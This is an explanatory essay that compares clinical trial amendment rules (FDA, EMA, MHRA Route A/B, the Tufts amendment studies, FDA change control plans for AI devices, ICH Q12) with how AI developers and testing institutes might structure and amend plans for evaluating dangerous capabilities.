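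The FDA generally does not recommend adjusting for multiplicity across the different drugs in a platform trial. Different drugs raise different clinical questions, and the expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the drugs share a protocol. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) also argues that such trials do not always need an adjustment. Dividing the allowed false-positive rate among the drugs would also be awkward, because the designers of an open-ended platform don't know how many drugs it will test. If they assume ten, each drug must meet a significance threshold of 0.25%. A company could avoid that threshold by running its own trial with its own placebo group, which would defeat the purpose of the platform.

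The argument on the other side is that a shared control group links the errors. If the control patients happen to do badly, every drug looks good at once. With two useless drugs and groups of equal size, the probabilities are:

| False positives | Separate trials | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 0.06% | 0.46% |

If two drugs are ineffective, testing them against a shared control instead of separate ones makes it slightly less likely that at least one wrongly succeeds, but about seven times more likely that both do. The FDA suggests that a larger control group can reduce this risk. Sponsors may also choose a platform for the wrong reason, as Framke lists a wish for looser control of Type I error among the motives for proposing one.

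The FDA makes an exception for several doses or formulations of the same drug, where it generally wants the sponsor to control the error rate across all of them. This distinction is sensible because a company that tests five doses and needs only one to succeed has five chances, whereas five companies with unrelated drugs have one chance each. If two unrelated drugs succeed against the same controls, a reviewer can check whether those controls did unusually badly instead of requiring stronger evidence from both drugs in advance.

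EMA has taken longer to reach a position. Its concept paper left open whether to control error for each comparison or for the whole platform, and scheduled a draft reflection paper for March 2024. Hofner, in *Setting the scene*, a presentation on its progress, said error across comparisons would have a key role and the paper might be late. EMA's guideline page, *Platform trials*, still says a reflection paper is needed. The FDA's position is still in draft. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA’s revised master protocols guidance*, reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked the agency for clearer categories of when to adjust and when not to.

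### A core plan with an appendix for each hazard

An AI developer and a testing institute could divide their evaluation plan the same way, putting what applies to every hazard in the core and what applies to only one hazard in that hazard's appendix.

| Core | Appendix for one hazard |
|---|---|
| No release above a threshold until the required safeguards are in place | The threshold and the safeguards |
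| A permitted false reassurance rate of 2.5% for each hazard | The number of tasks and the analysis that achieve it |
| Who runs the tests, who sees the results and who decides | The specialists whom this hazard requires |
| What the report must contain, including a list of open, suspended and closed appendices | The tasks, elicitation, harness and scoring |
| How an appendix enters or leaves | The conditions for retiring this particular test |

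The hypothetical plan from earlier would have a single appendix, containing the 200 cyberattack tasks and the 20% threshold. If the institute later wants to test whether the model can manipulate people, it drafts a second appendix. The developer can dispute the new tasks but can't demand a cyber threshold of 25% in return, because the cyber appendix isn't open for discussion. If someone finds a faulty answer checker in the manipulation test, the institute can suspend that appendix while the cyber test continues.

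Controlling error rates across appendices is simpler than in medicine if a model must pass every test to avoid all extra safeguards. A model that is dangerous in one respect then passes only if the test for that hazard misses it, which happens at most 2.5% of the time however many other tests there are. But each added appendix makes false alarms more likely. If a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one, so the developer has good reason to resist new appendices and to look for old ones to remove. The FDA's exception for doses also applies here if the plan lets a model pass by doing well on any one of several cyber tests.

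A developer that drops a danger test removes one way for its model to fail, whereas dropping celecoxib from STAMPEDE ended the drug's chance to succeed in that trial. An AI plan therefore shouldn't copy a rule that closes a trial arm after disappointing results, because it would end tests whose results disappoint the developer. The institute can stop early when a model is clearly over the threshold, but otherwise it should close an appendix only for reasons that the plan lists and that don't depend on the current model's score.

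The separation also works only for things that the hazards don't share. If the cyber and manipulation tests use the same harness, a fault in it affects both, even if each appendix lists the harness's version number separately. Results from one appendix can also reveal something about the others. The FDA warns that news of one drug's success or failure can hint at how the other drugs are doing. Similarly, a developer who learns that the institute obtained a surprisingly low cyber score may guess that its elicitation is weak and object less to the remaining tests.

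The biggest difference is that a platform trial has a shared randomised control group, which an AI evaluation usually lacks. If hospital care improves during a trial, the control group improves too, so the comparison remains fair. The institute compares the model's score with a fixed number, so when a second model scores higher on the cyber test than the first, it can't tell from the score whether the model is more capable, the harness is better or the solutions have leaked.

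Running an older model again alongside the new one helps explain a higher score. If the older model has also gained 8 points since its last test, the change probably lies in the test. A trial's statistician wants to remove drift over time, but a testing institute needs to keep some of it. If both models gained because the harness improved, the new model is that much more dangerous, because attackers can use the better harness too. The extra points mean little if both gained because someone published the answers. The older model's score cannot show which of these happened, so someone has to investigate.

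Some AI evaluations do have a randomised control. In an uplift study, researchers let some volunteers use the model while others attempt the same task with ordinary internet access. As in the example of drug C, they should recruit a new control group each time, because ordinary internet tools also improve. But even a perfect concurrent control can be falsely reassuring. Suppose 10% of the first control group succeed, while 14% of those with the model do. A year later, models of that kind are freely available, so 14% of the new control group succeed, while 18% of those with the latest model do. The increase is only 4 percentage points in each study, but the share of novices who can do the dangerous task has risen from 10% to 18%. An appendix for such a study therefore needs a limit on the total success rate as well as on the difference between the groups.

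## Which changes to a running trial need approval?

STAMPEDE's investigators needed approval from a regulator and an ethics committee before they could add abiraterone. A sponsor that only changes its phone number shouldn't have to wait for the same review, so trial law sorts unforeseen changes by how much they matter. The UK revised its categories in *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, which came into force on 28 April 2026 and renamed amendments "modifications", the term used in the EU.

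UK sponsors deal with two bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) authorises drug trials, and a research ethics committee weighs the benefits and risks to participants and checks how they give consent. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*, the agency's guidance on modifying an approved trial, has these categories:

| Category | Which changes | What the sponsor must do |
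|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial modification | Those likely to have a substantial effect on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data | Get approval after a full review |
| Route B substantial modification | Those on a fixed list, if the sponsor knows of no new significant safety concern | Get approval, which MHRA normally gives without a full review |
| Modification of an important detail | Those that the authorities should know about but that do not significantly affect safety or rights | Notify the authorities |
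| Minor modification | All others | Keep a record |

The sponsor decides which category a change belongs in. If the change is substantial, the sponsor also chooses between Route A and Route B and explains the choice in writing. If the change would turn the trial into an essentially different one, the sponsor has to apply for a new trial.

A change can qualify for Route B in three ways. First, a regulator in the US, the EU or the wider European Economic Area may have already approved it based on the same documents, as long as the trial is not the drug's first in humans. Second, it may be one of seven listed protocol changes, which include a new primary objective, new measurements for the primary endpoint, a design change that significantly affects the statistics, and a new definition of when the trial ends. Third, it may be one of several updates to the documents that describe the drug's known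 effects.

A known safety problem blocks Route B, the fast route, whatever the change. MHRA's *Confirmation of Route B Substantial Modification Criteria* (2026), a form that the sponsor signs, gives examples: another trial of the drug is on hold, urgent safety measures in another trial remain unresolved, or a regulator has restricted the drug after it went on sale. The sponsor only has to make reasonable enquiries, so an undiscovered problem does not block Route B.

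Some changes meet the definitions of both routes, because the regulations define Route A by a change's likely effect and Route B by a list. For example, a new primary objective is on the list and could easily affect the reliability of the data. MHRA's guidance gives the list priority, so a change on the list is eligible for automatic approval under Route B. MHRA may reject an application submitted under Route A if it should have used Route B.

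### Examples on each side of the line

Take a trial of a new drug for severe pneumonia, in which the primary endpoint is the number of days until a patient can breathe without extra oxygen. Going by the legal definitions and MHRA's examples, the sponsor should classify some possible changes as follows:

| Change | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group of patients on a higher dose | Route A | It exposes patients to new risks and adds a new comparison |
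| Make deaths within 28 days the primary endpoint | Route A | It changes what the trial can show |
| Time the endpoint with a bedside monitor instead of nurses' notes | Route B | It is a new measurement for the same endpoint |
| Allow more deaths before the trial must stop | Route A | It weakens a stopping rule that protects patients |
| End the trial at the last follow-up call instead of the last hospital visit | Route B | It changes only the definition of the trial's end |
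| Disband the data monitoring committee | Route A | It removes an independent check on safety |
| Recruit for three months longer, with the same treatment and monitoring | Important detail | The authorities should know, but patients face no new risk |
| Add an exploratory endpoint that uses data already in the records | Minor | It affects neither patients nor the main result |

Some changes are easy to misclassify. The regulations' Route B list includes any change to "the criteria by reference to which the relevant clinical trial ends", which a sponsor could read as covering a rule for stopping the whole trial after too many deaths. MHRA's form has the narrower wording "how the end of trial is defined", and its guidance lists stopping rules separately among changes outside Route B. The narrower reading makes more sense, because a weaker safety rule should not get automatic approval.

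It is harder to distinguish a new endpoint from a new way of measuring the existing one. If a trial replaces nurses' records with a bedside monitor, the monitor may show that a patient stopped needing oxygen a day earlier than the nurses would have recorded, and this may happen more often in one group than in the other. The switch could therefore change the trial's result even though the endpoint keeps the same name.

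A sponsor that wants to double the number of patients should use Route A, because MHRA places significant changes in the total number outside Route B. A change to the statistics alone might fall under Route B, but doubling the number also exposes more people to the drug.

Even low-stakes changes can be hard to classify. MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2025) classifies lengthening a trial as a change to an important detail, but changing its planned end date as a minor modification. A sponsor that recruits for three extra months will usually make both changes.

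An adaptation needs no further approval, as with STAMPEDE's celecoxib arms. The safety-reporting part of MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* applies this to trials that raise the dose in steps. If side effects reach a limit set in the protocol, the sponsor can halt the trial without filing a modification. It needs approval to depart from that rule or to restart the trial, and must supply evidence that restarting is safe. The sponsor can also halt a trial for safety reasons not foreseen in the protocol, but must then file a Route A application within 15 days.

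The MHRA or the ethics committee can also require a modification that is necessary for the trial's safety or scientific validity. They must give the sponsor at least seven days' notice and consider any objection it makes in that time.

### How long approval takes

After the sponsor applies, the authorities have 7 days to check that the application is complete, a step called validation. They then have 35 days to issue a joint decision on a Route A modification. For a Route B modification, MHRA sends its own approval within 14 days of validation.

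The ethics committee has no fast route, however. If a Route B change also needs the committee's opinion, the sponsor has to wait for a joint decision, which can take the full 35 days. The longest wait from submission is then 42 days, the same as for Route A, compared with 21 days if the change needs no ethics opinion.

After a refusal, the sponsor has one chance to supply further information, within 60 days, and the authorities then have 10 days to decide again. The whole process could take up to 112 days, though MHRA expects almost all applications to take less. After a second refusal, the sponsor can appeal or pay for a new application.

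"Automatic approval" is a slightly misleading name for Route B. The regulations allow MHRA to rely on the sponsor's statement that a change qualifies, without further assessment, but don't require it to. They also set the same 35-day target for both routes; the 14-day limit comes from MHRA's guidance. The sponsor must receive a decision before making the change, so it can't treat silence as permission.

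### The EU and the US

Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a modification is substantial if it is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability and robustness of the data. This is almost the same as the UK's test for Route A. Sponsors need approval for every substantial modification, and the regulation has no equivalent of the Route B list. Sponsors update the EU's trial database for smaller changes that still matter for supervision.

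US sponsors can often move faster. Under section 312.30 of title 21 of the US federal regulations, the sponsor of a Phase 1 trial, which is usually small and mainly tests safety, must file a protocol amendment for any change that significantly affects safety. In later phases, it must also file one for any change that significantly affects the study's scope or scientific quality. Examples include lengthening treatment, dropping a control group and dropping a test that monitors safety.

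The sponsor must submit the change to the FDA and get approval from an institutional review board, the US counterpart of an ethics committee. It can do these in either order and does not have to wait for FDA approval. An FDA official who dislikes the change can offer non-binding advice. To stop the study, the agency must impose a *clinical hold*, which it can do if participants face an unreasonable risk or if a later-phase trial clearly cannot meet its objectives.

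US approval can qualify a change for Route B in Britain. MHRA accepts, as evidence of that approval, confirmation that the FDA has gone 30 days without imposing a hold. But the FDA may not have examined the change closely in that time, and MHRA may then rely on the sponsor's statement. A change could therefore pass both regulators without either studying it in detail. Requiring the same documents in both countries rules out some abuse, but it doesn't prevent this.

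### Acting before approval

If participants face an immediate hazard to their health or safety, the sponsor and the investigator may take *urgent safety measures* at once, without waiting for approval from MHRA or the ethics committee. MHRA gives the example of a sponsor suspending recruitment at a hospital where far more participants die than elsewhere.

If a sponsor stops giving the pneumonia drug on 1 June, it should phone MHRA by 4 June, preferably within 24 hours, to explain the danger and what it has done. It must then send written notice to MHRA and the ethics committee by 8 June. During a pandemic that poses a serious health risk, written notice is instead due as soon as possible. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* originally allowed three days for written notice, and the new rules extended this to seven, the same as in the EU.

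MHRA then decides whether the measure was urgent. If MHRA agrees that it was, the sponsor has two weeks from the phone call to apply for a substantial modification covering what it has already done. The application may cover only the urgent measure, so a sponsor that had to stop giving the drug, for instance, can't also switch to a more convenient endpoint this way.

If MHRA disagrees that the measure was urgent, it tells the sponsor whether to do anything further. Failing to report an urgent measure may count as a serious breach of the trial rules.

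The US rule is similar. A sponsor may act immediately to remove an apparent immediate hazard, and then has to notify the FDA and the review board. In all three systems, sponsors may make a change before it is approved only to protect participants. A sponsor that discovers a flaw in its statistics has to follow the ordinary procedure, however urgent the flaw seems.

### Should the sponsor classify its own changes?

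Self-classification saves time because officials don't have to examine every change to decide how much review it needs. MHRA hopes that Route B will free its experts to concentrate on riskier trials. MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications pilot* (2026) reports an average processing time of 7 days for 26 applications between October 2025 and March 2026.

However, the pilot is weak evidence that the new system works. Under the terms set out in MHRA's *Route B substantial modification pilot*, automatic approval did not apply, and the agency contacted each sponsor to confirm approval or announce a full assessment. The pilot therefore tested whether staff could answer quickly. MHRA did not report how many of the 26 applications belonged in Route A, which would have better shown how far it can trust sponsors.

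MHRA checks each Route B application against the criteria and moves it to Route A if it does not qualify. It can also fully review a change that qualifies, and it may audit how sponsors use the scheme. If an application contains several changes, all of them must qualify for Route B, so that a sponsor cannot hide a higher dose among harmless edits.

The rule also narrows an apparent loophole for new objectives. A sponsor that changes its primary objective will often need a new primary endpoint too, which would send the whole application to Route A.

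Giving false or misleading information in a modification request is also now an offence, although MHRA's *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions* describes prosecution as a last resort. The law should deter sponsors from concealing a known safety problem, but it will do less to prevent debatable classifications, because a sponsor that calls a new endpoint a "new measurement" may sincerely believe it.

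A sponsor also risks less by wrongly choosing Route B than by wrongly choosing Route A. If it wrongly chooses Route B, MHRA tells it within 14 days and starts a Route A review without requiring a new application. The joint decision is still due within 35 days of validation, so the sponsor loses nothing. If it wrongly chooses Route A, MHRA may invalidate the application and require a new one. A sponsor in doubt therefore does better to claim Route B, which makes it important that MHRA checks the claim carefully.

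MHRA sees the documents under either route, but if a sponsor wrongly classifies a substantial change as minor, it can make the change without telling either authority at the time. The sponsor must keep a record and provide it on request, and the cover letter for its next substantial modification should list the minor changes made in the meantime. However, a sponsor that never applies for another substantial modification never has to write that letter. The weakest check is therefore on the most important decision, which is whether anyone outside the sponsor should review the change at all.

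The Route B list itself is the bigger worry if the aim is to prevent post hoc rationalisation. MHRA's test for Route B concerns new risks to participants. Neither the test nor the form that the sponsor signs covers whether the people proposing a change have seen the results. Yet the list includes new objectives and changes to the statistics, which are the kind of changes that can make a failed trial look successful.

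Suppose a sponsor wants to show that its new antibiotic cures more patients than an old one. The trial isn't blinded, so the sponsor can see that the new drug is curing 78% of patients and the old drug 80%. With 400 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7.6 percentage points worse to 3.6 points better, so the trial hasn't shown that the new drug is better.

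The sponsor now changes the primary objective to showing that its drug is not much worse than the old one. The endpoint is still the share of patients cured, so the change may qualify for Route B. The sponsor must also say how much worse is acceptable. The trial fails if it chooses 5 percentage points and succeeds if it chooses 8. The sponsor can make this choice knowing the results, and the change puts no patient in more danger.

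The sponsor still has to justify the change and consider how it affects the evaluation of the results. MHRA could order a full review, and the ethics committee might ask questions if the change needs its opinion. Regulators also examine the evidence again when the sponsor applies to sell the drug, and they can reject a margin that the sponsor chose too late. An AI evaluation plan that copied the Route B list would lack this later check if, as in the hypothetical plan, the test result alone determined whether the developer had to add protections before release.

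## How often are trial protocols amended, and why?

The UK's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026). That is about 2.7 amendments for every new study, though many of them must have concerned studies that began in earlier years.

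The most detailed figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. Kenneth Getz and his colleagues have run three main studies, each time asking drug companies for data on their protocols. Getz described the first in *Protocol Amendments* (2011) and the second in *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2016). The third appeared in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). In all three, an amendment meant a change that needed approval within the company and then from outside it, which is close to what trial law calls a substantial amendment.

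| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of data collection | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
| Companies | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Protocols | 3,410, approved 2006–2008 | 836, approved 2010–2013 | 950, completed 2016–2021 |
| Amendments | 3,596 | 984 | 2,188 |
| Protocols with at least one | 59% | 57% | 76% |
| Mean number, as reported | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Amendments divided by all protocols | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
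| Amendments divided by amended protocols | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

### What the average of 3.3 covers

Getz, Smith and colleagues report 3.3 amendments "per protocol", but this can't be an average over all 950 protocols, since 2,188 amendments divided by 950 is 2.3. CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* lists means of 3.1 for phase 1, 3.3 for phase 2, 3.5 for phase 3 and 2.4 for trials of drugs already on sale. These means can't cover every protocol either, because the overall average of 2.3 is lower than all four.

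The average of 3.3 amendments per protocol almost certainly covers only protocols that had at least one amendment. Getz (2012) confirms in a footnote in *Clinical Trial Complexity* that Tufts calculated the average this way in its first study. Dividing the number of amendments by the number of amended protocols gives exactly the reported 2.1 for the second study, but 3.0 instead of 3.3 for the third. The difference may come from which amendments Tufts counted. CenterWatch reports that the 3.3 includes insubstantial amendments, whereas Getz calls them all substantial in *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023).

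A sponsor who is planning a trial, and doesn't yet know whether it will need any amendments, should therefore expect about 2.3.

The reported 60% rise since the second study also needs some care because it starts from a low point. Amended phase 3 protocols averaged 3.5 amendments in the first study, 2.3 in the second and 3.5 in the third. The second study excluded amendments that applied to only one country or region, which may partly explain its lower average. The growth in the share of protocols with any amendment looks more reliable. Between the second and third studies, that share rose from 77% to 89% in phase 2 and from 66% to 82% in phase 3, so a different mix of phases can't explain the growth.

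### Why sponsors amend

In the first study, five causes accounted for about 77% of the amendments that companies categorised. Most have a rough counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Cause | Share of amendments | A comparable event in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| New safety information | 19.5% | Training turns up a hazard that the plan doesn't cover |
| A regulator's request | 18.6% | A government testing institute asks for another test |
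| Changed strategy | 18.4% | The developer decides to release the model more widely |
| Design flaws | 11.3% | The answer checker marks correct solutions wrong |
| Difficulty recruiting patients | 9.0% | Too few volunteers join an uplift study |

Design flaws and recruitment were among the top reasons in the second study, while regulators' requests and changes in strategy led in the third. By then, according to CenterWatch, 56% of amendments changed the trial's objectives and 43% changed its statistical analysis plan. These changes matter most for post hoc rationalisation, but the Tufts figures don't show how often the people who made them had seen results.

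Nearly 40% of amendments in the first study came before the first patient's first dose, when there were no results to react to. In the third, about a quarter came before the first patient's first visit, and Getz reports that people in the industry partly blame companies' haste in finishing their protocols.

Companies also rated 34% of amendments as at least partly avoidable in the first study and 45% in the second. In the third, they rated 77% as unavoidable, leaving 23% at least partly avoidable. According to Mott and colleagues, Tufts treats amendments due to protocol flaws and inconsistencies as completely avoidable, and those due to investigator feedback or poor recruitment as somewhat avoidable.

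Companies judged for themselves which of their amendments were avoidable, and some of their judgements seem generous, so the drop from 45% to 23% doesn't show that they now write better protocols. In the first study, they counted a change to a trial's objectives as unavoidable, although sponsors choose those objectives. A regulator may also request a change because of flaws that a more careful sponsor would have fixed before submitting the protocol.

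### What amendments cost

In the third study, an average of 260 days passed between noticing the need for an amendment and receiving the last approval from an ethics committee or similar body. Most of that time, an average of 215 days, fell between the first approval and the last. The phase 3 trials in the sample ran at an average of 120 sites in 14 countries, so they had many committees to wait for.

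Fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the trial, so for about seven months some sites worked under the new protocol and others under the old one.

It is harder to tell how much an amendment delays the whole trial. In the second study, trials with a substantial amendment took about three months longer than those without one. In the third, the time from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit was nearly three times as long. But amended trials are also larger and more complex, with about 25% more endpoints, and longer trials have more time for a need to amend to arise. These comparisons therefore can't separate the delay that amendments cause from delay that would have happened anyway.

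The cost figures are based on very little data. The first study put the average cost of an amendment at $453,932, but Milligan (2012), in *Impact of protocol amendments, bias and quality in industry-funded trials*, points out that this average came from only 20 amendments. Getz used it to estimate that avoidable amendments cost the industry roughly $2 billion a year, and called the calculation crude.

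The second study used data on 52 protocols from seven companies and reported median direct costs of $141,000 for a phase 2 amendment and $535,000 for a phase 3 amendment. These are still the latest figures of their kind. IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Protocol Amendments* (2026), a consultancy's review, reports that companies completed only about 1% of the cost questions in the third study. That is too few to show whether amendments have become more expensive.

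### Evidence from outside Tufts

The companies in the Tufts studies volunteered, and they collected and coded their own data. For the third study, Tufts asked them to pick protocols at random but had to rely on them to do so. Tufts appears to have published nothing newer than the 2022 data, since *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026) still used that data in August 2026.

Mott and colleagues selected the 100 most recent eligible trials in two journals of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder of health research in Britain. They compared each trial's final report, protocol and public registry entry, and found 846 changes to methods after ethical approval, spread across 90 of the 100 trials.

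The trials averaged 8.5 changes each, which isn't comparable with the Tufts averages because one amendment often contains several changes. About 41% of the changes only clarified something. But 190 changes affected the trials' outcomes, and only a third of those appeared in the registry. Only two of the 62 changes to the analysis appeared there.

The researchers could find a reason for only 24% of the changes. Among the reasons given, recommendations from oversight committees were the most common, at 10%, followed by Covid-19, though the missing reasons could change this order. New safety data accounted for 2.5% and regulators' requirements for 3.4%, far less than in the first Tufts study. The lower share for safety data is roughly what one would expect, since early drug trials, which made up much of the first Tufts sample, are more likely to produce new safety information.

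Other samples produce lower rates:

- Joshi (2023), in *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, examined 100 studies sponsored by one English hospital trust and found that 53 had at least one amendment. Most of the 100 were observational. Among the 22 randomised trials, 14 had been amended.
- *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the guideline on trial protocols, puts the share of trials that modify an approved protocol at between 34% and 59%.
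- *Analysis of integrated clinical trial protocols in early phases* covers 2,969 applications for early drug trials. The average was 1.4 substantial amendments, counting trials that had none, with no significant difference between commercial and non-commercial sponsors.

The 76% figure therefore comes from large companies' drug trials and may be too high for research in general. Even by the lowest estimate, a third of trials changed a protocol that experts had written and an ethics committee had approved.

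### Planning for amendments in AI evaluation

Sponsors with decades of experience still have to amend their protocols, so an AI developer and a testing institute should expect to amend their plan too. The plan needs a procedure for amendments and the resources to carry them out. In the hypothetical plan, that would mean naming the people who can approve a change, giving them a deadline, and reserving enough staff time and computing to rerun the 200 tasks. Without those resources, anyone who discovers a broken answer checker has to ignore it or delay the release, and will be under pressure to ignore it.

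Making amendments too easy is risky. Staff whom Joshi interviewed said some teams rush the first application because they know they will amend it later. A developer could similarly sign a vague plan and settle the difficult points once it has some idea of how the model performs. The parties can discourage this by recording every change in one public place, with its date and the reason for it. Few of the trials that Mott and colleagues examined did so.

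They can also find many of the flaws before they sign. Of the changes in the NIHR trials that had a known date, 25% came within six months of ethical approval and 45% within a year. That is about 2.2 changes per trial in the first six months, compared with about 0.6 if the changes had been spread evenly over the average of seven years between approval and publication. Mott and colleagues suggest that unclear or impractical instructions come to light when sites start recruiting.

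An institute can rehearse its whole evaluation on an older model in a few days, which trial researchers can't easily do with real patients. The rehearsal would expose a faulty harness or an ambiguous scoring rule without revealing anything about how the new model will score.

The trial figures are a poor guide to how many amendments an AI evaluation will need. Trials last for years, during which medical guidance changes and companies rethink their strategy, while testing a model may take only weeks. The parties can often finish under the plan they started with and save improvements for the next model. If they agree on the plan months before the model is ready, circumstances have more time to change.

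An AI evaluation plan also should not copy the pace of trial amendments. Much of the 260-day average comes from trials having many sites, and an evaluation may have only one. But even a single approval can take too long. Figures obtained by Joshi show that the Health Research Authority took an average of 48 days to approve a substantial amendment in 2019/20. At that speed, a three-week evaluation would end before a change to it was approved.

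## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

Getting approval beforehand avoids having to wait for it during an evaluation, and US medical device law allows something like this. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining. A manufacturer normally has to file a new marketing submission for each significant change. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without filing a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's methods.

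A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is optional, and the law allows one for any kind of device. For devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts, which the August 2025 reissue keeps.

### What goes into a change plan

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more patients or accepting images from another make of scanner. The description should also cover how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same update. No change may take the device outside its intended use.

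The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, how experts will determine the right answer for each case (the *reference standard*), and how the manufacturer will keep test cases away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will prompt a change, such as a drift in the data.
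- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria.
- Update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first separately and then together. Two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination, for example if retraining makes the model rely on a signal that a newly permitted sensor measures badly.

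The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version, and accepted a loss of up to 2 percentage points of accuracy each time, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points without any of them failing.

### One change inside the plan and one outside

The guidance gives the example of software that monitors intensive care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but if the original detected 90% of unstable patients and the margin were 3 percentage points, a retrained model could detect as few as 87% and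 still meet this condition.

The manufacturer retrains the model on new data and tests it according to the protocol. False alarms fall significantly. Sensitivity drops to 89%. The confidence interval for that change runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.2, which is within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users and documents the change, and the FDA does not review the change.

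In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new marketing submission before it can claim this ability, because the plan covered only detection and contained no method for testing predictions.

### When a change fails, or the plan itself has to change

The protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording any unresolvable failure to meet the acceptance criteria and not implementing that change. But the manufacturer may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause is unrelated to the plan. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance explicitly distinguishes between resolvable and unresolvable failures.

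Retesting is reasonable if, say, a corrupted file spoiled the first test. However, the guidance asks for an investigation of such faults only after a failed test, and a corrupted file can also make a bad update pass. An AI evaluation plan could reduce this problem by requiring the same checks whether the update passes or fails.

A manufacturer that makes a significant change without following its plan will probably need a new submission. If it sells the changed device without one, the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

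Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The FDA asks for a summary of the edits and, where practicable, a version with tracked changes, and it focuses its review on the biggest changes. A shorter type of submission may be enough if there are well-established methods for evaluating the edits. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that a plan applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorised it with, so a manufacturer that significantly changes the device in some other way has to establish the plan again.

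### How manufacturers have used these plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The researchers suspect there are barriers to using the plans that nobody has yet identified. Many of the devices also predate the final guidance, and some manufacturers may not intend to update their devices.

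Uptake seems to be growing in radiology. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The researchers scored each plan's public documentation out of 8, and the average was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, because manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from the public versions. Neither study measured whether devices became better or worse after an update.

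At least one published paper describes a real update. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the model under an authorised plan. They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data they had kept out of training. The plan required the new version to meet the original's targets and to be no more than 10 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears).

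| | Old version | New version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed comfortably, though it classified only six more of the 300 patients correctly. The margin was wide for a device that finds 41% of cases, because a 9-point drop would mean missing about a fifth of the patients it now detects. The developers acknowledge that reusing the same patients is not independent validation. If they keep choosing updates by their scores on these patients, the scores will increasingly overstate the device's performance.

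### Agreeing in advance on evidence for a factory change

Drug manufacturers have a similar tool, the *post-approval change management protocol*, in which the company and the regulator agree what evidence a future change will need. ICH Q12, a guideline adopted in November 2019 on managing changes to approved drugs, describes this protocol.

Suppose a company expects to move production of a tablet to a second factory. It first submits a protocol that describes the move, the risks, the studies it will do and the results it must get, such as tablets from both factories dissolving at the same rate. It also proposes a route for reporting the change, usually a quicker one than such a change would otherwise require. After the regulator approves the protocol, the company does the studies. If the results meet the criteria, the company sends them to the regulator by the agreed route and may or may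 not have to wait for a further decision. If they don't, it has to use the ordinary procedure.

A PCCP normally lets the manufacturer make the change without sending the FDA the results, whereas a company using Q12 still reports them. Q12 makes the protocol itself easier to revise. The company can normally replace a test or an acceptance criterion by notifying the regulator, if the new one is at least as good at revealing how the change affects the drug. Larger revisions may need approval.

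### Changing the product and changing the test

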